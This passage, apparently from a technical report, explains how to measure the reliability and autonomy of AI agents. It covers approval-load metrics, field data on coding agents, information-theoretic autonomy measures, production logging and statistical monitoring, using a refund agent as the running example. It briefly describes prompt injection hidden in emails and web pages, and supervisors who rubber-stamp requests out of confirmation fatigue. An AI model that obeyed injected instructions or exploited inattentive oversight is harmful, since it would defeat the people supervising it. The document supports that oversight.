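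Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define two measures of how much approval an agent needs. They study agents that read emails and web pages in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. The software labels data as trusted or untrusted and asks a person to approve any action that its security rules can't clear. If vᵢ is the number of such actions in task i, then

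human-in-the-loop load = Σ vᵢ, over completed tasks only

TCR@k = (completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate, so TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no approvals at all.

Suppose the refund agent attempts ten disputes. It completes four without approval, three with one approval each and one with four approvals, and it fails the other two after six requests each. Its load is 7, its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 70% and its TCR@4 is 80%. Staff receive 19 requests in total, but the load leaves out the 12 from the failed disputes. Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks because a real supervisor would probably notice the lack of progress and stop the run. But an agent can also lower its load by completing fewer tasks, so the load is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

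The table shows how four designs performed with OpenAI's model o3-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The last load is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

| Design | Human-in-the-loop load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when the security rules can't clear an action | 32.4 | 35.5% |
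| Also hides untrusted text from the planning model (FIDES) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Also plans around the security rules (Prudentia) | about 17 | 59.1% |

The top two rows differ in when the software asks for approval but have the same overall completion rate. The two measures therefore depend on the approval rule as much as on the agent. With another model, o4-mini, the load was 19.2 for Prudentia and 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, but its load per completed task was still 46% lower.

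Prudentia reduces the number of requests it makes by sometimes asking the user for broader approval. If an email contains ten tasks, it can ask the user to vouch for the whole email instead of approving ten separate actions. This counts as one intervention, but the user takes a larger risk with that single answer.

Prudentia had a load of zero with all four models tested on WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks such as posting a comment. Its TCR@0 ranged from 50% to 85% depending on the model and website. An agent that needs no approvals can therefore still fail half of its tasks.

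No supervisors took part in these experiments, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful run. They also warn of *confirmation fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests begin to approve them without thinking. An action that passes the security rules can still be wrong. For example, an agent can miscalculate a refund from trustworthy data.

### Field data from coding agents

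Data from ordinary use are scarcer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models, including interactions through its coding agent, Claude Code. It measures the length of each *turn*, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

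The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be right, but the study acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. If an agent spent a 45-minute turn entirely on writing output, a version that wrote 2.5 times as fast would finish in 18 minutes and be just as independent. A tool that hangs would lengthen the turn without making the agent more independent. Turn lengths also can't be compared with time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people.

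Approvals and interruptions give conflicting pictures of how users change with experience.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also take on harder tasks. Alternatively, the experienced users may have worked differently from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February was a heavy user, averaging about five sessions a day.

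Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than errors. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. It attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore overestimate an agent's failure rate.

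The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. If developers trained it never to ask, its turns would get longer and its intervention count would fall, but its work would probably get worse.

Interventions by the company's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that staff stopped paying attention. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the number of interventions per session also depends on session length.

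Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls from other companies' agents. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, Anthropic couldn't see any review outside its service. It also couldn't link calls into runs or separate real work from tests, so it couldn't use these data to calculate interventions per run or the time between interventions.

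The Claude Code results come from one product, which people use mainly for software. Programmers can often check an agent's work by running the code. Shop staff checking a refund may have to reread the whole dispute, so they might supervise an agent quite differently.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions by the agent.

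The number of actions per prompt also depended on the user. It was about five when Claude rated the user a novice at the task and 12 when it rated the user an expert, so Claude Code seemed more than twice as independent with experts. Much of this gap came from differences in the work. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the model and other factors, Anthropic found that each step on the five-point expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions per prompt, or about 41% from novice to expert. Anyone comparing two agents by actions per prompt should therefore test them with similar users.

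### When fewer interventions mean worse supervision

The number of interventions depends on the supervisor's attention as well as the agent's errors. If an agent makes 10 errors in 100 hours and its supervisor notices 8, she intervenes every 12.5 hours on average. If she notices only 4, she intervenes every 25 hours. The agent then appears to need half as much help, but it makes as many errors as before, and the number that go unnoticed has risen from 2 to 6.

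More generally, if λ is the agent's error rate, d is the share of errors that the supervisor notices and f is the rate of unnecessary interventions,

mean time between interventions = 1 / (λd + f).

This interval equals the mean time between failures only if the supervisor catches every error and never steps in needlessly. In the example, a supervisor who caught 8 errors and also stepped in 12 times without cause would reduce the interval to 5 hours.

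Planted errors can help estimate d. If staff catch 8 of 20 planted wrong refunds, d is about 0.4, so if they also catch 4 genuine errors in 100 hours, that suggests about 10 occurred. The estimate is rough because 8 of 20 is consistent with a d from about 0.2 to 0.6. That uncertainty alone would put the number of errors between about 7 and 18.

Disengagement rates for self-driving cars provide a precedent. Waymo's rate in the Californian records was far lower than Zoox's. Its software may have been better, but its drivers may also have waited longer before taking over, or driven on easier roads.

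Trends in the intervention rate are just as ambiguous. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, which compounds to 58% over a year. The rate would have fallen by the same amount with no change in the software if drivers had come to take over in only 42 of every 100 situations where they once would have. Rewarding a low count could worsen the problem, since a shop that pays staff a bonus for stepping in less often gives them a reason to let doubtful refunds through.

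### Autonomy as self-determination

Intervention counts don't measure how far human input shapes an agent's behaviour. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed measuring the extent to which a system, rather than its environment, determines its next state. Let Sₙ be the agent's internal state at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment, which here includes instructions from people. If the environment influences the agent but the agent can't influence the environment, the measure is

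Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

This is the information that the agent's current state gives about its next state to someone who already knows the recent history of the environment. If the agent fully controls its environment, that history is the agent's own doing, so the measure leaves it out:

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ).

Suppose the refund agent's state is its current plan, either a refund or store credit, and a supervisor sends it one of two messages at every step. The two plans are equally common, as are the two messages, and the messages don't depend on the plan.

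| What the agent does next | A₀ (bits) | A* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the plan that the supervisor names | 0 | 0 |
| Picks a plan at random | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its plan whatever the supervisor writes | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps or switches its plan as the supervisor tells it to | 1 | 0 |

Neither measure rewards random choice in this example. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) expresses Aₘ as a difference between two entropies, which subtracts any uncertainty that the agent's own state doesn't resolve. But an agent that sticks to a wrong plan while its supervisor tells it to stop gets the maximum score.

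The measures give different results in the last row, where the agent obeys every message but its next plan also depends on its current one. Bertschinger and colleagues note that when a system and its environment influence each other, their measures can't show which one caused a correlation. They define a causal version for systems whose structure is known, but say it is still a problem when outcomes depend on the system and environment in combination. Causal measures also require experiments. Albantakis explains that researchers have to put the system into chosen states and see how it reacts, because it may never enter some of them by itself.

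In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) applied the measures to small agents trained with rewards. One agent collected food from the corners of a five-by-five grid, and its state was the set of corners it might be heading for. Both autonomy measures fell as its behaviour approached the optimum, probably because good behaviour left it fewer options. Like empowerment, these measures can therefore give a competent agent a low score.

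Another agent had to reproduce a repeating, partly hidden pattern of symbols. When the researchers hid more of it, the agent's own memory accounted for a larger share of the information about its next state. Ingel and colleagues sorted the memory into 15 levels and estimated the probabilities by counting over 600 time steps. With six environment states, there are 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 possible combinations of current memory, next memory and environment. The agent may have visited only a few of them, but such plug-in estimates tend to be too high when data are sparse.

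Language-model agents raise a further problem because a researcher has to decide what counts as the agent's state. If the state is the whole transcript so far, each state contains the previous one, and A₀ reduces to H(Sₙ | Eₙ), the uncertainty about the earlier transcript. An agent that recorded ten coin tosses would then gain 10 bits of "autonomy", even though the measure is meant to exclude noise.

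### A four-part profile

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) uses four numbers to describe an agent's autonomy relative to its human supervisor. In the formulas, a stands for the agent and h for the supervisor.

| Type of autonomy | Formula | What a shop would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic: independent beliefs | 1 − I(Bₐ; Bₕ) / H(Bₐ) | The beliefs B of both about the same cases |
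| Executive: acting outside what the supervisor would approve | 1 − P(action is in the approved set) | The supervisor's chance of choosing each possible action |
| Evaluative: different goals | ‖Uₐ − Uₕ‖ / max ‖U − Uₕ‖ | The value U that each places on every outcome |
| Social: starting its own communications | C_self / (C_self + C_dir + 1) | Counts of self-initiated and human-directed messages |

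Only the measure of epistemic autonomy uses entropy, although all four measures are called information-theoretic. Executive autonomy is measured as a probability, evaluative autonomy as a distance between two sets of values, and social autonomy as a ratio of counts.

Epistemic autonomy comes closest of the four to measuring independence from human input, but it does not distinguish between competence, error and noise. Suppose half of all customers qualify for a refund, the agent and supervisor each form a yes-or-no belief, and any errors are equally likely in both directions.

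| Case | Epistemic autonomy |
|---|---|
| The agent is always right and the supervisor is right 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| The supervisor is always right and the agent is right 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| The agent guesses at random | 1 |
| The agent always believes the opposite of what the supervisor believes | 0 |
| Both read the correct answer on the order page without consulting each other | 0 |

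The formula doesn't distinguish an agent that corrects its supervisor's mistakes from one that adds its own, and it gives the top score to guesswork. Tibebu and Shemtaga say a score of zero means that human input fully determines the agent's beliefs. The last row is a counterexample, because the agent scored zero without any human input.

Executive autonomy relies on an unusual definition of approval, in which an action counts as approved if the supervisor would choose it with a probability above 1/(2|A|), where |A| is the number of possible actions. With four possible actions, the threshold is 12.5%. If a supervisor would look up the order 90% of the time and track the parcel 10% of the time, tracking the parcel counts as unapproved, even if she would have no objection to it. Records of real approvals would be easier to obtain, but they would measure what the supervisor allows rather than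 what she would choose, and confirmation fatigue would distort them.

A shop could not read the agent's values, or its supervisor's, from a log. It could count messages, but it would have to decide whether messages to the warehouse about missing parcels are "human-directed" when the agent sends them under a standing instruction. The social score also depends on how long the shop keeps counting. An agent that starts all its communications itself scores 0.5 after one message and 0.99 after 99.

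Tibebu and Shemtaga also offer a single coefficient for agents that don't fit their main model:

β = 1 − I(A; εₕ | εₐ) / H(A),

where A is the agent's action, and εₕ and εₐ are what the supervisor and the agent know. Consider an agent that carries out every order exactly. The orders are part of what the agent knows, so the supervisor's knowledge adds nothing to a prediction of its actions. The mutual information is zero and β is 1, so a perfectly obedient agent gets the highest possible score.

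Nobody appears to have published an estimate of Bertschinger's measures or the four-part profile for a deployed language-model agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga chose the values in their examples, such as an epistemic autonomy of 0.85 for an imaginary diagnostic model, and generated random profiles for 3,000 synthetic groups of people and agents. They say these simulations test their theory's consistency, and that applying it to real systems would require estimating the profiles from agents in production.

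A shop could learn more by replaying a dispute many times in a test copy of its payment system, each time randomly telling the agent to pay or to stop. If the agent always obeys and both instructions are equally common, the instruction carries 1 bit of information about the action. If the agent ignores the instructions, they carry none. Because the shop knows which instruction was right for that dispute, it can also check whether the agent disobeyed a right instruction or a wrong one.

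## Estimating the measures from production records

Most of what a shop knows about its agent comes from the records of ordinary customers. The shop can estimate only the measures that the saved fields support, because nobody can fill in a missing field later. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software records, has drafted a set of fields for generative AI. The table compares the fields a shop needs with those in the draft, *Gen AI*.

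| Field | Why the shop needs it | OpenTelemetry's draft fields |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | To weight results by the real mix of requests | None; the nearest is the name of the workflow |
| Versions of the agent and model | To compare results before and after an update | Agent version, model requested and model that answered |
| Versions of the tools | The same | Tool definitions, but no version number |
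| Each action and its result | For entropy, mutual information and the order of actions | Tool name, arguments and result |
| Time | For exposure, delays and outages | Start and end of each operation |
| Cost | To compare designs | Tokens, but not money |
| Interventions | To measure dependence on staff | None |
| How the run ended | To separate failures from runs that customers abandoned | Type of error, and why the model stopped writing |
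| Later check of the outcome | To count failures | Name, score and explanation of an evaluation |

The shop can add the missing fields itself. It should also keep both the model name it requested and the one the provider returned, because a provider may answer a request for a general model name with a particular dated version.

### What current logs contain

An actual log may have far fewer fields. An earlier draft of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the type of operation and the provider's name in every record. Records should also include the agent's version when it is available. Messages, instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. A shop that doesn't want to store messages could save the type of request and the correct refund instead. Pan, Hong and Xie would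 let firms protect sensitive content if they keep enough to reconstruct the event. They would also log permission checks, changes to the agent's memory and the severity of each failure.

The format is still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the fields to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. Some products already use the fields. For example, Claude Code fills in many of them itself, according to documentation from Honeycomb, a monitoring software company.

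According to Young's *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), commercial monitoring platforms capture traces, token costs, response times, quality scores from rubrics or models, and increasingly user feedback. But a quality score based on the conversation doesn't measure the outcome.

Developers mostly rely on people for that check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use. 74% of the agents depended mainly on human evaluation, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmark, relying instead on expert feedback or on comparisons between versions in live use. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, so their logs would contain few long unassisted runs for estimating a hazard. The data are developers' own reports, gathered partly through the researchers'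 professional networks, and the paper cautions against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Missing fields can make even a controlled comparison hard to interpret. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. Its two data sets both contained scores for the same 23 tasks, but OpenClaw's outcome differed between them on eight tasks and NanoBot's on ten. The records did not link scores to runs, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had behaved differently or someone had scored the same run differently. The more detailed data set contained 30 failures but gave a cause for only seven.

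Monitoring software may also keep only some of the traces to save storage. Suppose it keeps every run with a tool error and one in ten of the others. If 1,000 of the shop's 40,000 runs had a tool error, the log contains those 1,000 and 3,900 others. Tool errors then appear in 20% of the saved runs, compared with 2.5% of all runs. The shop can correct this by counting each of the other saved runs ten times, but only if it knows the rule the software used.

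### Joining production to a test bench

Production records contain the real mix of requests but seldom include the same request twice, so we can't tell from them whether a run failed because the request was hard or because the run was unlucky. Testers can repeat tasks freely on a test bench, but the mix of tasks is usually artificial. Flehmig and colleagues report that early monitoring methods that worked on curated test sets often failed in deployment, where inputs are unstructured and come without correct answers.

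Replay combines the two kinds of evidence. The shop draws a random sample of recent requests of each kind, including ones that failed or that customers abandoned. For each request, it restores the accounts to their state when the request arrived, then runs the agent several times in a copy of the shop's systems that can't move real money. It weights the results for each kind of request by that kind's share of production requests. Suppose the shop replays 50 requests of each kind, with five runs per request.

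| Kind of request | Share of production | Success rate | All five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | 70% | 99% | 97% |
| One item from a larger order | 20% | 95% | 85% |
| Part gift card | 8% | 70% | 40% |
| Late return | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| Unweighted average | | 76% | 58% |
| Weighted average | | 94.7% | 88.3% |

Production records with a good outcome check could have given the 94.7%, but not the 88.3%, which is pass^5 for the requests that customers actually make. The standard error of a weighted average is

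√(Σ w² s² / n),

where w is a kind's share of production, n is the number of requests replayed and s² is the variance of their success rates. For the success rate in this example it is at most 1.3 percentage points, and late returns add almost nothing to it because their weight is so small. A shop that wants a precise overall rate should therefore replay more of the common requests, while one that is worried about costly errors on late returns should replay more of those.

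A replay can differ from the original in ways that affect the result. An order that was 28 days old when the customer wrote will be past a 30-day limit if the request is replayed a week later, unless the copy restores the original date. If the agent asks a question that it didn't ask the first time, the log contains no reply, so the tester needs a person or another model to play the customer. The shop can test the copy by replaying requests with the same version of the agent that handled them in production. If the failure rates in replay and production differ by more than chance would explain, the copy fails to reproduce some condition that affects the agent's results.

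Flehmig and colleagues distinguish between a change in the inputs and a change in the correct answers. Reweighting can deal only with the first, such as a rise in gift-card orders after Christmas. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the correct answers change, and it has to mark the same requests against the new ones. For kinds of request missing from the sample, Flehmig and colleagues recommend software that flags unfamiliar inputs for a person to examine.

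### When the checker makes mistakes

Staff can't check every refund, so a shop might have a model look for failures. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the checker flags and c the share of successes that it clears. It then flags a share f of all runs, where

f = p × s + (1 − p)(1 − c), which gives p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

If the checker flags 12% of runs, catches 80% of failures and clears 95% of successes, the estimated failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 runs, that is about 93 failures. The checker would catch about 75 of them and also flag about 45 of the 907 successes, so more than a third of its flags would be false alarms.

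The result depends heavily on c. If the checker clears 93% of successes instead of 95%, the estimate drops to 6.8%, and if it clears 97%, the estimate rises to 11.7%. The correction is useless for very rare failures. If an agent pays wrongly in 0.15% of runs, the checker would flag 5.1% of its runs, compared with 5.0% if the agent never failed. No shop knows its checker's accuracy well enough to interpret that difference.

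Values of s and c from a test set may also be wrong for production. A checker may miss more errors on gift-card orders than on damaged items, so its overall accuracy changes with the mix of requests. It is safer for staff to review random samples of both flagged and unflagged runs from production. In this example they would find failures in about 62% of the flagged runs and 2.1% of the unflagged ones, and

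0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.021 = 0.093.

Reviewing only the flagged runs would miss a fifth of the failures. But the unflagged sample has to be fairly large, because four failures among 200 unflagged runs are consistent with a failure rate from 0.5% to 5%. That range alone means the overall failure rate could be between about 8% and 12%.

Some outcomes take weeks to emerge, and Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues list delayed feedback among the difficulties of evaluating agents. If customers report half of all wrong refunds within two weeks and the rest later, last week's refunds will look better than last month's even if the error rate hasn't changed. The shop should compare groups of refunds at the same age, for example by counting only the errors found within 30 days of payment.

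### Runs that customers abandon

A customer who closes the chat halfway through may have found her answer or given up. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 800 succeed, 50 fail and customers abandon 150. The failure rate is 5% if all the abandoned runs would have succeeded and 20% if all would have failed. Leaving out the abandoned runs gives 5.9%, which is correct only if they would have failed as often as the others.

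Following up with some of these customers narrows the range. If the shop contacts a random 50 of the 150 and finds that 15 still had an unsolved problem, it can estimate that 45 of the 150 failed, which makes the overall failure rate 95 in 1,000, or 9.5%. The shop may be able to get the same information with less work from the customers' later behaviour, since many of those with an unsolved problem will write again within a few days. For failures at a particular step, a Kaplan-Meier curve uses the part of each run that the shop observed.

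Crashed runs can leave misleading values. In the larger data set used by Salman and colleagues, ten records each had zeros for starting time, processor use, memory use and trace length, and all ten runs had failed. The researchers treated the zeros as missing values but still counted the runs as failures. Deleting the ten records, nine of which belonged to OpenClaw, would have made both systems look more successful.

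Customers can also stop using the agent. Young points out that monitoring platforms show this only as an unexplained fall in usage. Losing these customers can lower the measured failure rate. For example, the agent that fails on 60% of gift-card orders would seem to improve if those customers learned to phone the shop instead.

### Resampling by task

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. If the data include several runs of each task, the analyst should draw whole tasks, each with all of its runs. Drawing single runs would treat five runs of one task as five different tasks.

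Kohli's formula for the effective number of votes also works for repeated runs if the share of variance between tasks replaces the correlation between models. When that share is 0.6, five runs of each of 200 tasks give as much information as about 294 independent runs (1,000 / 3.4). Resampling single runs would then produce an interval about half as wide as it should be.

Salman and colleagues compared two systems on 100 tasks, of which OpenClaw completed 31 and NanoBot 25. To estimate the uncertainty in the difference, they drew 100 tasks with replacement 20,000 times, keeping the two systems' results on each task together. The 95% interval for the difference was −3 to 15 percentage points, so the data don't establish that either system is better. The researchers add that the interval doesn't measure reliability from run to run, because each system attempted each task only once.

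In production, the right unit to resample may be a customer or a day. Three messages from one customer about the same kettle provide less evidence than messages from three customers, and a faulty payment tool can spoil every refund in an afternoon. Resampling whole days accounts for such shared failures, but the shop needs many days of records. A bootstrap from four days, like one from four tasks, is unreliable because it can only redraw the same four results.

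### Detecting a change after an update

Updates can make an agent worse. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that newer models sometimes broke existing workflows, which led some teams to keep old models running alongside new ones. A shop that does this can compare the two versions by sending each request to one of them at random. This is better than comparing the week before an update with the week after, because a sale or a public holiday may have changed the mix of requests.

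Small changes take many runs to detect. A shop needs about 3,800 checked runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. At 6,720 requests a week, the agent handles that many in four days. But if staff check only 5% of requests, the comparison takes more than 11 weeks per version, so checking is usually the bottleneck.

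Detecting a difference between two versions takes fewer requests if both versions replay the same ones. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 requests and the new one fails on 30. If each version ran on a separate sample, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.15). If both ran on the same 1,000 requests, and the update fixed five failures and introduced 15, McNemar's test gives p = 0.04.

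A provider may also change a model without telling its customers. To catch this, the shop can keep a running total called a *CUSUM*. It chooses a normal failure rate p₀ and a rate p₁ that it would want to know about. After each checked run it adds

ln(p₁ / p₀) for a failure, or ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) for a success,

and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. With p₀ = 2% and p₁ = 4%, a failure adds 0.69 and a success subtracts 0.02. If the shop investigates when the total passes 4, it will notice a doubling of the failure rate after about 400 checked runs on average. While the rate stays at 2%, it will get a false alarm about once in 10,000 runs. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection, and Pan, Hong and Xie recommend choosing a method according to the cost of each.

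These figures assume independent runs, and Pan, Hong and Xie warn that dependence between successive records breaks the assumptions of simple tests. One broken tool could cause six failures in an hour and set off the alarm, though the shop would probably want to know about the fault. Signals that don't require checking outcomes, such as the frequency of tool errors or the mix of actions, can reveal a change sooner, but they can't show that the agent has become worse, because the customers may have changed instead.

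### Turning text into categories

Estimates of entropy and mutual information also depend on the analyst's choice of categories, because text and actions usually have to be sorted before they can be counted. If 1,000 refunds all have different amounts, the plug-in entropy of the amount is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the analyst sorts the refunds into full, partial and none, the entropy can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

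Both choices are valid, but they measure different things. For the agent that always matched one of four tools to the request, the mutual information between request and tool was 1.75 bits. It falls to 1.06 bits if the analyst merges the two most common tools, tracking a parcel and looking up an order, into one "reading" category. Merging categories can't increase the true mutual information, but it can hide a distinction that matters, such as whether the agent paid the buyer or a stranger.

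Software can also form the categories, as TraceToChain does by clustering similar steps. This saves work but makes versions of the agent harder to compare, since a new version may word the same messages differently, which can put them in different clusters. The shop should choose its categories before looking at the results, apply the same ones to both versions and check whether its conclusion holds with coarser or finer categories.

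### Bias in entropy and mutual information

Finer categories also increase the bias of a plug-in estimate. If two variables are independent, their true mutual information is zero, but chance makes some combinations more common than others in any finite sample. The estimate can't be negative, so these accidents always push it up. For variables with a and b categories and N records, the average estimate is about

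(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 50 states, 20 actions and 1,000 records, the bias is 49 × 19 / 1,386 = 0.67 bits, which could be mistaken for a sizeable influence, since the actions have at most 4.32 bits of entropy. With 10,000 records, the bias falls to 0.07 bits. With four states, four actions and 1,000 records, it is less than 0.01 bits.

The formula is an approximation that works best when every combination occurs several times. Here there are 1,000 possible combinations and 1,000 records, so each combination occurs only once on average. If all the combinations are equally likely, the actual bias is about 0.78 bits, so subtracting 0.67 bits would still leave about 0.11 bits of apparent influence.

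Entropy estimates have the opposite bias, because a small sample misses rare categories. The *Miller-Madow correction* adds (a − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where a is the number of categories observed and N is the sample size. For the ten late-return answers, which fell into three groups, it adds 2 / (20 ln 2), or 0.14 bits, raising the estimate from 1.30 to 1.44 bits. The correction can't account for all the answers that the ten samples missed.

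A shuffled-data check estimates the bias without a formula. The analyst randomly reassigns the actions to different records, which destroys any link with the results, and recalculates the mutual information. The average over 1,000 shuffles gives the bias for independent data. If the original estimate is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is unlikely to explain it.

The shuffle must break only the link being tested. To measure how much an action adds to what the current state already predicts, the analyst should swap actions only between records with the same state. Otherwise the shuffle also breaks the link between state and action. Steps within a run are related, so treating them as interchangeable can make a chance pattern look significant. Swapping whole runs between customers with the same kind of request avoids this.

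Subtracting the shuffled average is a reasonable correction when the link is weak, but it subtracts too much when the link is strong. If an agent always uses a separate tool for each of four request types, only four of the 16 combinations occur, and the plug-in estimate is slightly too low. With 100 records, its bias is about −0.02 bits and the shuffled average is about 0.06 bits, so subtracting that average would make the error larger.

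He and colleagues rounded negative estimates up to zero because their estimator, unlike a plug-in estimate, sometimes gave small negative values. This rounding brings back an upward bias. If the true value is zero and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, their average after rounding is 0.04 bits. An analyst who plans to average many estimates should keep the negative ones.

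### How much a sample can guarantee

Researchers can calculate a confidence interval for mutual information if they know how many categories each variable has. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) starts by limiting how far the observed frequencies are likely to be from the true ones. The distance adds up the differences over all combinations, on a scale from 0 to 2. With probability 1 − α it is at most

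√((2/n) × ln((2^(ab) − 2) / α)),

where n is the number of records. With 1,000 records and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.17 for a table of four by four categories but 1.18 for one of 50 by 20. The method is useful only when this distance is small, and reducing it to 0.1 for the larger table would take about 139,000 records.

Without any limit on the number of categories, the problem is much harder. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that calculates a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that for N of at least 50, the bound will be no higher than

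2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits,

at least 96% of the time, however much information the variables really share. With 1,000 records, the limit is 27 bits.

The proof relies on the fact that a sample contains little information about values that don't repeat in it. Suppose a shop has 1,000 emails, all different. They might come from an endless variety, but if there were only ten million equally likely emails, with an entropy of 23 bits, a sample of 1,000 would still have a 95% chance of containing no repeats. A method that used such a sample to guarantee an entropy much above 23 bits would be wrong if there were only ten million possible emails. The same limit applies to mutual information, which can't exceed entropy.

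The limit matters for long texts, such as emails and their summaries, that may share hundreds of bits. Guaranteeing that they share at least 100 bits would take about 90 trillion records. The limit doesn't affect a shop that wants to know how four tools relate to four kinds of request, because the tool and the kind of request share at most 2 bits.

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee of a lower bound. They train one model to predict one of two variables without using the other, and a second model to predict it from the other, then subtract the second model's average error (in bits) from the first's. Each average error overestimates an entropy, so the difference could be too high or too low. In their experiments with artificial data, this method was more accurate than the lower-bound methods. Someone using it to compare two summarisers would have to trust that its estimates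 are off by similar amounts for both.

### When logs can reveal an action's effect

More records don't help if the agent always acts the same way. Suppose it pays every refund below 50 dollars and sends the rest to staff. The logs contain no case where it paid a 60-dollar refund without staff, so we can't learn from them what would happen if it did.

Even when the agent's choices vary, the reason for the variation may also affect the result. Suppose half of the customers are calm and half are angry. The agent offers store credit to 90% of the calm customers and 10% of the angry ones, and gives everyone else a cash refund. If 5% of calm customers and 45% of angry ones complain whatever they are offered, then 9% of those offered credit complain, compared with 41% of those offered cash. Store credit therefore seems to prevent complaints, although it has no effect on them.

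If the log recorded customers' moods, comparing calm customers only with calm ones and angry customers only with angry ones would remove this illusion. A more dependable method is for the shop to choose at random in a small share of the cases where both offers are acceptable, and to record the probability of each choice. The agent's own sampling can also supply this randomness. If the model samples its next action from a fixed probability distribution, only chance determines which action it takes for customers with exactly the same history. Identical histories hardly ever occur in production, but a replay can restore one history many times and force each action in turn. However, a replay can't reproduce how a real customer would react.

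### Data needed for each measure

The table lists what a team would need to estimate the main measures. "Ordinary logs" means traces of actions, results, times and versions, without repeated runs or a reliable check of the outcome.

| Measure | Data needed | Do ordinary logs suffice? | Main bias | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Checked outcomes and exposure | No | Checker errors and abandoned runs | Review flagged and unflagged samples; follow up abandoned runs |
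| Time between outages, availability | Start and end of each outage | Yes | Outages that nobody noticed | Send regular test requests; report confidence bounds |
| Severity-weighted rate | Loss from each failure | No | Missing the rare, very large losses | Set a separate target for each class of failure |
| pass^k, outcome consistency | Repeated runs of the same task | No | An artificial mix of tasks | Replay production requests and weight by frequency |
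| Confidence measures | Stated confidence and checked outcomes | No | Too few failures to compare | Add reviewed failures, weighted by how common they are |
| Hazard | The step where each run first failed, and how it ended | Only if someone finds the first error | Mixing easy and hard tasks | Repeat tasks; use Kaplan-Meier curves within each kind |
| Time horizon | Time a skilled person needs for each task | No | Guessed human times | Time staff on a sample of real tasks |
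| Action entropy | Actions and the kind of request, in fixed categories | Only if the same situations recur | Too low in small samples; customers' variety counted as the agent's | Repeat runs; correct for sample size |
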